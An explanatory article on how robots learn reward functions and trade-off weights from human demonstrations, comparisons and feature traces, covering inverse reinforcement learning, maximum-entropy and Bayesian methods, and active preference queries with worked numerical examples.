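# Learning reward functions and trade-off weights from human feedback for robots

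## What a robot's reward function contains

A reward function assigns a number to a robot's behaviour, with higher numbers for more desirable behaviour. The robot's software searches for the behaviour with the highest total. When a task has conflicting goals, such as finishing quickly and keeping people safe, the reward function also determines how much of one to give up for the other, such as how much delay to accept to avoid an injury. Reward learning, a branch of robotics and machine learning, infers this function from people's demonstrations, choices and ratings, so that a programmer does not have to write it by hand.

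### States, actions and features

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to act by maximising reward. A state is everything about the task at a given moment that the robot's decision may depend on. In the running example of *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a robot reaches towards an object on a desk, and the state includes the positions and velocities of both. An action is what the robot does next, such as a command to its motors. Each action leads to a new state, often with some randomness, according to a rule called the dynamics. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete reach. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state.

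Some researchers define the reward as a function of the state alone, others of the state and action, and others of the state, the action and the next state. In each case, the rewards along a trajectory add up to the return, and the best policy has the highest average return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that utility theorists call the return a utility, while control engineers flip the sign and minimise a cost.

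A feature is a measured quantity that the reward counts, such as time lost or distance from a person. The usual way to combine features is to multiply each by a number, its trade-off weight, and add up the results:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. Because the formula is linear, the return of a trajectory depends only on its feature totals. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write this return as R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), where ξ is the trajectory and Φ(ξ) is the sum of its features. Two trajectories with the same totals therefore get the same return, even if their events happen in a different order. A feature missing from the list has no effect on the return. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger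 comfort. It may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways its passengers would hate.

### A search mission with two goals

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a task small enough to work through by hand. A person searches a series of buildings, any of which may contain a threat. At each building, a robot recommends whether to deploy a second, armoured robot for protection. Deploying the armoured robot takes extra time but prevents the injury that a threat would otherwise cause. The person decides whether to follow the recommendation, which is why trust matters in this task too.

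The reward has two features, health lost and time lost. Let w now stand for the health weight alone, and give time the remaining weight, 1−w:

R = −w × (health lost) − (1−w) × (time lost)

In their simulation, Bhat and colleagues set both losses at 10. An unprotected person who meets a threat loses 10 units of health, and deploying the armoured robot costs 10 units of time whether or not there is a threat. Suppose the probability of a threat is p. Deploying then has a certain reward of −10(1−w). Going in unprotected has an expected reward of −10wp, since the injury happens only a fraction p of the time. Deploying is better when 10wp is larger than 10(1−w), that is, when

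p > (1−w)/w

| Health weight w | Time weight 1−w | Deploy when the threat probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (never) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With the equal weights in the top row, the robot never has reason to recommend protection, because deploying it always takes 10 units of time, while going in unprotected reduces health by at most 10 units and usually by less on average. If the health weight is below 0.5, the threshold rises above 1, so even a certain threat would not justify the delay.

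The table also shows when an error in the weight matters. At a building with a threat probability of 0.5, the recommendation changes at a health weight of about 0.67. A robot that estimates the weight as 0.7 when it is really 0.6 will give the wrong advice there, but the same error does not affect its advice at a building with a probability of 0.9.

The rule covers one building at a time and holds the weights constant, though a person might reasonably care more about time as the mission's time limit approaches.

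### Units and scale

Using ten for both penalties hides the fact that health and time have no common unit. If an injury has penalty H and a deployment has penalty C, the threshold becomes (1−w)C/(wH), which depends on how someone chose to measure H and C.

In the version of the mission that Bhat and colleagues ran with human participants, an injury removed 5 health points and a deployment took about 15 seconds. With those raw numbers and a health weight of 0.7, the formula gives a threshold of 1.29, so the robot never recommends protection. If the same delay is measured in minutes, as 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.02 and the robot recommends protection almost everywhere, even though the person's priorities have not changed. Restoring the original behaviour while keeping minutes would require lowering the health weight from 0.7 to about 0.04.

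A weight therefore has meaning only in relation to the units of its feature. One remedy is to put the features on a common scale first. To score team performance, Bhat and colleagues used the percentage of health remaining and the percentage of the 25-minute mission left. This scale is still a choice, because one per cent of a person's health may not be equivalent to one per cent of the mission time.

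The same problem comes up in Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task in which a craft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight features, and Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, note that the default weights are on vastly different scales. Ranking the goals by the size of their weights would be a mistake, because a feature's influence on the reward depends on its weight multiplied by how much the feature varies.

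Multiplying the *whole* reward by a positive constant, by contrast, does not change the best policy. If every reward in the search mission doubles, the expected rewards of deploying and not deploying both double, and whichever was larger stays larger. (A negative constant would reverse every preference.) Only the ratios between weights affect the best policy, so researchers fix the overall size of the weights by convention. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues keep the length of the weight vector at or below 1. Bhat and colleagues make their two weights add up to 1, which leaves one unknown number to learn.

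### Why researchers learn the weights

An engineer could guess one unknown number, but real tasks have more features, and hand-written reward functions have a poor record. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared two trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate totals, seven scored the crash trip higher.

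Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes after 500 metres ends up with 400 points, while a parked car has none. Each number looks sensible alone, and the fault appears only in the total over a trajectory.

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose weights, trained the car, watched what it did, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process. Knox and colleagues object that this can fit the weights to one learning algorithm and one test setting, with unknown effects elsewhere.

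Tuning the weights is hard even for experienced practitioners. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight Lunar Lander weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw the total reward their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Craft trained on the first group's rewards touched the landing pad in 20% of attempts, against 63% for the second group. With so few participants, the size of that gap is very uncertain (the standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points). Both groups made many adjustments, about 50 per person in the first and 44 in the second.

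When a language model writes the reward function, the trade-off weights still have to be chosen. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods in which a model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. Most of the rewards were again weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly tuned coefficients. In a simulated care task, one resulting policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

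Learning the weights from people starts from judgments that are easier to make than setting the weights directly. Few people could say how many metres of progress would make up for a collision, but most can say which of two drives they prefer. However, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues learn only the weights and assume that the features are known in advance, so if nobody thought to measure contact force, feedback cannot produce a weight for it.

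### Learning a reward and copying a person

A robot could also copy what people do without using a reward function. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, trains a policy to reproduce the action a person took in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the person's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises it, and the robot then uses that function to plan.

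Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment can leave a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues describe a car that learns to merge by imitating a few demonstrations, then meets an aggressive driver unlike any it has seen, and has an accident because it follows the demonstrations closely. In the search mission, a robot might copy a person whose health weight is 0.7 and learn to deploy above a threat probability of 0.43. If a faster armoured robot then halves the time cost to 5, the copied rule stays at 0.43, but a robot that had learned the weight would recompute the threshold as 0.21.

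This holds only if the robot has found the right reward, and behaviour does not always reveal it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) stress in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards can lead to the same best policy. For example, suppose two people with health weights of 0.6 and 0.8 search buildings where the threat probability is always 0.9. Both deploy every time, but in buildings where the probability is 0.4, only the second still deploys. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of human behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics need not give the right policy under another, even when the two are nearly the same.

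*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well learned rewards transfer to new dynamics in small simulated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 expert demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 unfamiliar sets of dynamics. Methods were scored by worst-case regret, which is the most reward lost by the expert's own standard, multiplied by 100. When all the demonstrations came from a single set of dynamics, reward learning did slightly worse than cloning, at 18.2 against 15.1. When they came from ten different sets in turn, its regret dropped to 3.2. A copying method designed to cope with varied dynamics reached 4.9 on the same training sets, so variety in the demonstrations accounts for much of the gain. In a second experiment, with less evenly varied training sets, that copying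 method's regret was 24.5, while the best version of reward learning reached 12.6. Learning a reward can therefore help in new conditions, but the demonstrations have to be varied enough to identify the reward.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

Inferring weights from behaviour requires an assumption about how they are connected. Under the simplest assumption, that people always choose the better option, a single slip could permanently mislead the robot. For example, if a person with a health weight of 0.7 once went in unprotected at a threat probability of 0.5, the robot would conclude that the weight is below 0.67 and rule out the true value.

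Most researchers use the noisy-rational model instead, also known as the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in reward. For the search mission, leaving aside the influence of the robot's advice, the formula is

P(deploy) = exp(κ·R₁) / [exp(κ·R₁) + exp(κ·R₀)]

where R₁ is the expected reward of deploying and R₀ that of going in unprotected. The number κ is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. (Many papers write it as β.) The same form covers whole trajectories: the probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory ξ is proportional to exp(κ·R(ξ)). Bıyık notes that the model has support from psychology and neuroscience.

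When κ is zero, the person picks at random, so their choices carry no information about the weights. As κ grows, the model approaches the strict threshold rule, under which the person always picks the better option. With a health weight of 0.7 and a threat probability of 0.5, deploying is worth −3 and going in unprotected is worth −3.5, a gap of 0.5. With κ at 1, the value Bhat and colleagues gave their simulated people, the person deploys 62% of the time; with κ at 10, more than 99%. At a threat probability of 0.9, the gap widens to 3.3, and the person deploys 96% of the time even with κ at 1. Mistakes are more common when the two options are close in value, roughly as one would hope from a model of a sensible but fallible person. It can't represent mistakes that consistently lean in one direction, such as excessive caution.

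The overall scale of the reward does not affect the best policy, but it does affect the predicted choices. Doubling every reward widens the gap at a probability of 0.5 from 0.5 to 1, which raises the predicted share of deployments from 62% to 73%. Doubling κ has the same effect. A robot therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences but chooses inconsistently, or has mild preferences and chooses consistently. It needs a fixed scale for the weights before it can meaningfully estimate κ.

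## Inferring weights from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers weights that would explain people's demonstrations. Researchers developed the classic versions between 2000 and 2008. Later robots use much of the same calculation, but often with a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

### The procedure

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee past a seated person. Its reward has two features: how long the movement takes, and how much of it passes close to the person. The robot can learn the two weights as follows:

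1. A person demonstrates the task several times, guiding the arm by hand or by remote control, while the robot records the states.
2. The robot adds up each feature along each demonstration and averages the totals.
3. It picks trial weights.
4. It plans with those weights and adds up the same features along the trajectories it would choose.
5. It compares the two sets of totals, adjusts the weights to bring them closer together, and goes back to step 4.

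The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most methods as alternating between two coupled steps, updating the reward and updating the policy. If the robot's planned movements take longer than the demonstrations, for instance, the reward update should penalize time more heavily. Planning usually takes the most computation, because each new set of weights creates a new planning problem.

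### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Under such a reward, the demonstrated action in every state must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. Oh gives a short derivation of this condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

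A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that meet it. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they preferred a reward that makes the demonstrated policy beat the next-best alternative by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, so that most states end up with none. These tie-breakers are sensible, but they come from the researchers and not from the demonstrator, who may have only slightly preferred the demonstrated behaviour to the alternatives.

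More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove the problem, because the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about the best behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this, and prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for people who choose somewhat randomly. This agrees with the simulations by Villin and colleagues, in which learned rewards transferred well only after training on varied dynamics. For the same kind of people, demonstrations under two different discount factors can also resolve the ambiguity. A discount factor is a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further away they are in time.

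### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing the true weights. Let μ(π) be the average feature totals that a policy π produces, with later features discounted. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's average return is w·μ(π). The difference in return between the person and the robot is therefore

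w·μ(person) − w·μ(robot) = w·(μ(person) − μ(robot))

If the length of w is at most 1, this difference is at most the distance between the two lists of totals. So a robot whose totals are within 0.1 of the person's loses at most 0.1 of return, whatever the person's weights are.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. A designer can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the robot can mix several by choosing one at random before each run.

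Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five driving styles. The learned collision weight was −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for one who tried to hit other cars. Two other styles show why the planning step matters. The demonstrator's average for the collision feature was 0.06 in both. One driver stayed off the road and steered back on to hit cars, and the learned collision weight was 0.11. The other kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic, so the crashes were a side effect of staying in the lane. For that driver, the learned weights were only 0.01 for collisions and 0.81 for the middle lane.

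These weights looked sensible, but the theory does not guarantee this. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and a person picked each driving policy by inspection after 30 rounds. The theory does guarantee performance, but only with far more data than the experiments used. For 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 when the highest possible return is 10, the formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to be 95% sure of success, whereas in practice one short drive was enough to reproduce each style.

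### Keeping several possible rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with ambiguity by giving each possible reward a probability. The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities before it sees any demonstrations. It then applies the noisy-rational model to each action it observes, and rewards that made the action likely gain probability. The result is the posterior:

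P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

In the search mission, the robot watches a person who works without its advice and whose health weight is either 0.6 or 0.8. It at first considers the two weights equally likely. The person then deploys the armoured robot in a building where the threat probability is 0.4. With a rationality coefficient of 1, someone with a weight of 0.6 would do so 17% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.8 would do so 77% of the time. The posterior probability that the person's weight is 0.8 is therefore 0.77/(0.77 + 0.17), or 82%. If the threat probability had been 0.9, the deployment rates would have been 80% and 99%, and the posterior would have been only 55%. The robot learns much more from the same action in a building where people with the two weights would tend to choose differently.

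The robot can act on a posterior by planning with the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the resulting policy has the lowest expected loss. In the 82% case, the average health weight is 0.76, so the robot would deploy above a threat probability of 0.31. If the true weight is 0.6, this threshold is far too cautious, because the person would want protection only above 0.67. Seeing this risk requires the full posterior rather than just the average weight.

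Their analysis also shows that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's tie-breakers select the single most probable reward given a prior belief that most states have rewards near zero. In simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's method. The demonstrators were imperfect software agents, so the experiment did not test whether the noise model fits people.

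### Maximum entropy

The Bayesian method applies the noisy-rational model to one action at a time, which can distort the probabilities of whole trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good routes between two places. One route separates at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, although a driver has no reason to favour any of them.

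Ziebart and colleagues also saw a gap in feature matching: many different mixtures of behaviour can produce the same totals. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities that still match the demonstrated totals. When actions have predictable outcomes, this leads to

P(ξ | w) = exp(w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals for trajectory ξ. The denominator Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·Φ(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisy-rational model for whole trajectories, with the rationality coefficient absorbed into the size of the weights. Equally good routes now get equal probabilities.

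The robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If Φ̄ is the average of the demonstrated totals, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w·Φ̄ − log Z(w)

The gradient of L gives the direction in which to change the weights. The gradient of the first term is Φ̄. For the second, the chain rule gives the sum of Φ(ξ′)·exp(w·Φ(ξ′)) over all trajectories, divided by Z(w). Dividing each exponential by Z(w) turns it into a probability, so the whole expression is the average feature total that the model predicts:

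∇L(w) = Φ̄ − Σ P(ξ′ | w)·Φ(ξ′)

The gradient is the demonstrated totals minus the expected totals. When the gradient reaches zero, the totals match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

### One update by hand

Suppose the arm with the coffee cup has three possible trajectories, and a person demonstrates the task ten times. The robot should keep both features low, so their weights should be negative. The robot starts with −1 for each.

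| Trajectory | Time | Closeness | Demonstrations | Predicted share before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 3 | 2 | 21% | 26% |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 7 | 58% | 58% |
| Wide | 5 | 0 | 1 | 21% | 16% |

The returns are −5, −4 and −5, which produce the predicted shares in the fifth column. These shares give expected totals of 3.21 for time and 1.21 for closeness. The demonstrations average 3.0 and 1.3. The gradient is therefore −0.21 for time and +0.09 for closeness, which means the model's trajectories are slower than the person's and keep further away. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are −1.11 for time and −0.96 for closeness, and the expected totals move to 3.07 and 1.35.

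Repeated small updates end at about −1.71 and −1.48, where the predicted shares are exactly 20%, 70% and 10%. Time now counts 1.16 times as much as closeness. Both weights have grown in magnitude because the person chose the middle route more consistently than the starting weights predicted. If all ten demonstrations had followed the middle route, the weights would have kept growing without limit, since larger weights would always have made that route more probable. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

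Real tasks have far too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculated how often the model would visit each state, working backwards from the end of the task and then forwards from the start. They applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the routes predicted with the learned weights shared 78.8% of their distance with the driver's actual route. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival learning method gave 77.7%. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning the weights at all, and the maximum-entropy model added about one percentage point.

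For tasks with random outcomes, the 2008 method relies on an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, bases each choice only on what has happened so far, not on future random outcomes. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

### Neural-network rewards

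All these calculations need a list of features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that maps a description of the state to a reward. The update is much the same. Training raises the reward of states that the demonstrations visit more often than the model predicts, and lowers it for states they visit less often. The network can learn its own features, including nonlinear relationships that a weighted sum would miss.

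A neural network needs more data than a reward function with only a few weights. Ten demonstrations were enough to determine two weights in the coffee example. A network with 27 inputs and two layers of 128 units has about 20,000 adjustable numbers, so many settings will fit ten demonstrations but assign different rewards to states that nobody demonstrated. The network also has no single weight that shows how much delay the robot would accept to keep its distance, which makes the trade-off harder to inspect or correct.

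### What happens when a feature is missing

A short list of features needs less data, but leaving out a feature can distort the other weights. Suppose the person in the coffee example does not mind the cup coming close and only wants to protect a laptop beside them, but the robot has no laptop feature. If every trajectory that passes near the person also passes over the laptop to the same extent, the ten demonstrations would look the same as before, and closeness would again get a weight of −1.48. If someone then moves the laptop to the other end of the table, the robot will still keep the cup away from the person and may carry it straight over the laptop. More demonstrations with the laptop beside the person would only make the robot more certain of the wrong weight.

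If no known feature varies with the missing one, the person's behaviour looks erratic, because nothing in the robot's reward accounts for it.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, used this apparent inconsistency as a warning signal. When a person pushes the arm away from its planned path, the robot estimates the rationality coefficient for that correction. A low value means the known features explain the push poorly, so the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. However, this check would fail in the room where the laptop sits beside the person, because closeness would explain the push well and the robot would not ask.

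To teach a feature, the person gives the robot a few feature traces. For the laptop, they start with the arm above it and move the arm away until the distance seems comfortable. The robot treats the feature as falling steadily along the way, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the robot-arm experiments, gives 741 such pairs. Ten traces give about 7,500 comparisons, including those that treat the starting points of different traces as equal in value, and likewise the end points. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then uses the original push to set the feature's weight, based on the difference in feature totals between the corrected and planned paths.

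### The robot-arm test and user study

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on a real seven-joint robot arm, using traces from an expert. Each of three tasks had two known features, one of them irrelevant, and one missing feature, which was distance from a laptop, the table or a person, depending on the task. For comparison, they trained a maximum-entropy neural network to learn the whole reward from expert demonstrations. This network also had access to the known features and received more recorded states, an average of 61 per demonstration compared with 39 per trace.

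The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Feature traces gave a more accurate reward than demonstrations with every amount of data they tried, and the errors shrank as they added traces. The network trained on demonstrations did not improve with more of them, and its results depended heavily on which ones it received. Paths planned from ten traces also scored better under the true reward than paths planned from ten demonstrations. However, the researchers had to train on either positions or orientations, because accidental correlations between the two interfered with learning, and the method learned a complicated feature about passing between two objects only roughly.

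Twelve people then taught the same three missing features in a simulator, since the pandemic ruled out sessions with the arm. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. Combining these features with expert corrections produced more accurate rewards than those the neural network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, all 12 people had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study does not show whether people can identify what the robot is missing themselves, or how they would teach something as vague as comfort.

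Feature traces also don't determine the trade-off between features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as purely supplementary because the weights have to come from another kind of feedback. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people taught each feature separately with traces and then used demonstrations to teach how the features combine.

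### Demonstrations in recent robot work

Some newer methods use language to tell the robot which parts of a demonstration matter. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person gives a demonstration along with an instruction. The language model GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalises the reward network if its output changes when only an irrelevant part changes. If the instruction is to keep the cup away from the laptop, GPT-4o might mark the positions of the cup and the laptop as relevant and the person's position as irrelevant, which would remove the confusion in the coffee example. The method relies less on the demonstrations and more on the language model, so a part of the state that the model wrongly marks as irrelevant becomes a missing feature again.

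Other work relaxes the assumption that demonstrations are nearly optimal. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes one method that learns from a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, and another with which a robot can learn from people whose movements are restricted and then outperform them.

Learning a reward on a physical robot has long been slow because the robot has to practise again each time the reward changes, often over thousands of attempts. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) cut the learning time to less than 40 minutes for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Their robot arms received recorded observations of the task, such as camera images, but not the demonstrator's motor commands or a hand-written reward. A neural network learns to give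 high rewards to what happens in the demonstrations and low rewards to the robot's own attempts so far, much like the demonstrated-minus-expected difference in the maximum-entropy gradient. Meanwhile, the robot learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan.

The researchers trained each method three times per task and compared theirs with behavioural cloning, which did receive the motor commands.

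| Task | Learned reward, best saved version | Learned reward, final version | Behavioural cloning, best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking and placing | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Placing a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

A reinforcement-learning method given action-labelled demonstrations, and a hand-designed reward where one was available, never succeeded in the same practice time. Han and colleagues picked the best saved version after testing how often each version succeeded, so its figures are biased upward. In the final version, the learned reward clearly outperformed cloning only at picking and placing, and it did much worse than cloning at pushing a block.

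## Inferring weights from comparisons and ratings

People can often recognise a good movement that they could not demonstrate. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and driving aggressively. In such cases, a robot can infer its trade-off weights by repeatedly showing a person two movements and asking which they prefer.

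### From a choice to a probability

Suppose a robot shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. The noisy-rational model gives the probability that the person chooses A:

P(A) = exp(κ·R(A)) / [exp(κ·R(A)) + exp(κ·R(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(κ·R(A)) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the two returns are the same and approaches 1 as A gets better. Statisticians call this use of it the Bradley–Terry model. Because the return is a weighted sum, the difference in the brackets is w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)). Features with equal values in both trajectories cancel out, so a choice between two equally fast movements gives no direct information about the weight for speed.

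Suppose A is 2 units faster than B but 1 unit riskier, and κ is 1. The robot has two candidates for the person's weights for speed and safety, (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), and initially assigns them equal probability. With the first pair, which favors safety, A's return minus B's is 0.3×2 − 0.7×1 = −0.1, and the person chooses A with probability 0.475. With the second, which favors speed, the difference is 0.7×2 − 0.3×1 = 1.1, and the probability is 0.750.

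If the person chooses A, the posterior probability of the speed-minded weights rises to 0.750/(0.750 + 0.475), or about 0.61. If the person chooses B, it falls to 0.250/(0.250 + 0.525), or about 0.32. Choosing A is weak evidence because a safety-minded person would also choose it almost half the time. If the person made the same choice again with a similar pair, the probability would rise to 0.71.

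### Fitting weights to many answers

Instead of keeping a probability for each candidate, the robot can look for the single set of weights that makes all the answers most probable. The usual way is to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

L(w) = −Σ log P(chosen trajectory | w)

The choice of A adds 0.74 to the loss under the safety-minded weights and 0.29 under the speed-minded ones. Confident mistakes add much more. If a set of weights gives only a 1% chance to the answer the person chose, that answer adds 4.6.

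When the person chooses A, the loss falls fastest if the weights move in the direction

κ·(1 − P(A))·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))

This is the maximum-entropy gradient again, the chosen trajectory's features minus their expected value under the model, but with only two possible trajectories. An answer that the model already predicted with near certainty barely changes the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the choice of A moves the safety-minded weights from (0.3, 0.7) to about (0.41, 0.65), which raises the predicted probability of A from 47.5% to 54%.

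The same calculation covers several other kinds of answer. Bıyık treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) interprets a correction as a comparison, since a person who improves the robot's movement presumably prefers the new version to the original.

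### Choosing the next question

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that a choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. A robot that needs to learn ten weights could exhaust a person's patience if it chooses the pairs poorly. In active learning, the robot uses its current posterior over the weights to choose the next question.

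Sadigh and colleagues chose questions to remove as much of the space of weights as possible. In the example above, if the two weights add up to 1, a perfectly consistent person who chooses A must have a speed weight of at least one third, so the answer would eliminate all lower speed weights. With a person whose answers are noisy, no weights are eliminated outright, but the probability of each candidate set of weights shrinks according to how unlikely those weights made the answer. The volume removed is the total probability lost before the robot rescales what remains to add up to 1.

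Choosing A shrinks the two candidates from 0.5 each to about 0.24 and 0.38, which removes 0.39. Choosing B would remove 0.61. The robot does not know which answer it will get, so it averages over both:

Expected volume removed = Σ P(q)·(1 − P(q))

Here q is a possible answer and P(q) is its probability averaged over the candidates. The result for this question is 0.47. In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions. For each question, the method builds new trajectories that the car can physically follow.

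The expected volume is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely, which is when the robot has the most doubt about what the person will say. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical trajectories also reaches this maximum, even though the person has to guess and the robot learns nothing. They explain that the method works in practice because the search usually settles on some other question before finding this one.

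Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. One way to write it is

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

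| Question | Safety-minded person chooses A | Speed-minded person chooses A | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A 2 units faster, 1 riskier | 47.5% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.06 bits |
| A 10 units faster, 10 riskier | 2% | 98% | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removed gives the useless question in the first row the same score as the excellent one in the last row, and a higher score than the one in the middle. Information gain ranks them correctly.

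### Questions that people can answer

A question can be ideal in theory but too hard for a person to answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues describe a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect answer would eliminate half the range, the most a two-option question can do, but the speeds are so close that the person may struggle to choose.

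Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed, with κ at 1. A person whose favourite is 8 would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time. If the robot offered 2 and 8 instead, the comparison would still divide the range at 5, but this person would choose 8 more than 99% of the time.

In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by information gain learned the weights faster than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues then ran a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final trajectory learned from those questions. The researchers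 omitted this comparison for the real robot because planning its best trajectory took too much computation. Before starting, participants ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent, so people who have not thought about their priorities may answer less reliably.

Information gain is a reliable way to choose questions only if the robot's model of the person is accurate. If the robot assumed a rationality coefficient of 20 in the plate example, it would put the chance of a correct answer to the 4.9-or-5.1 question at 98% and might well ask it.

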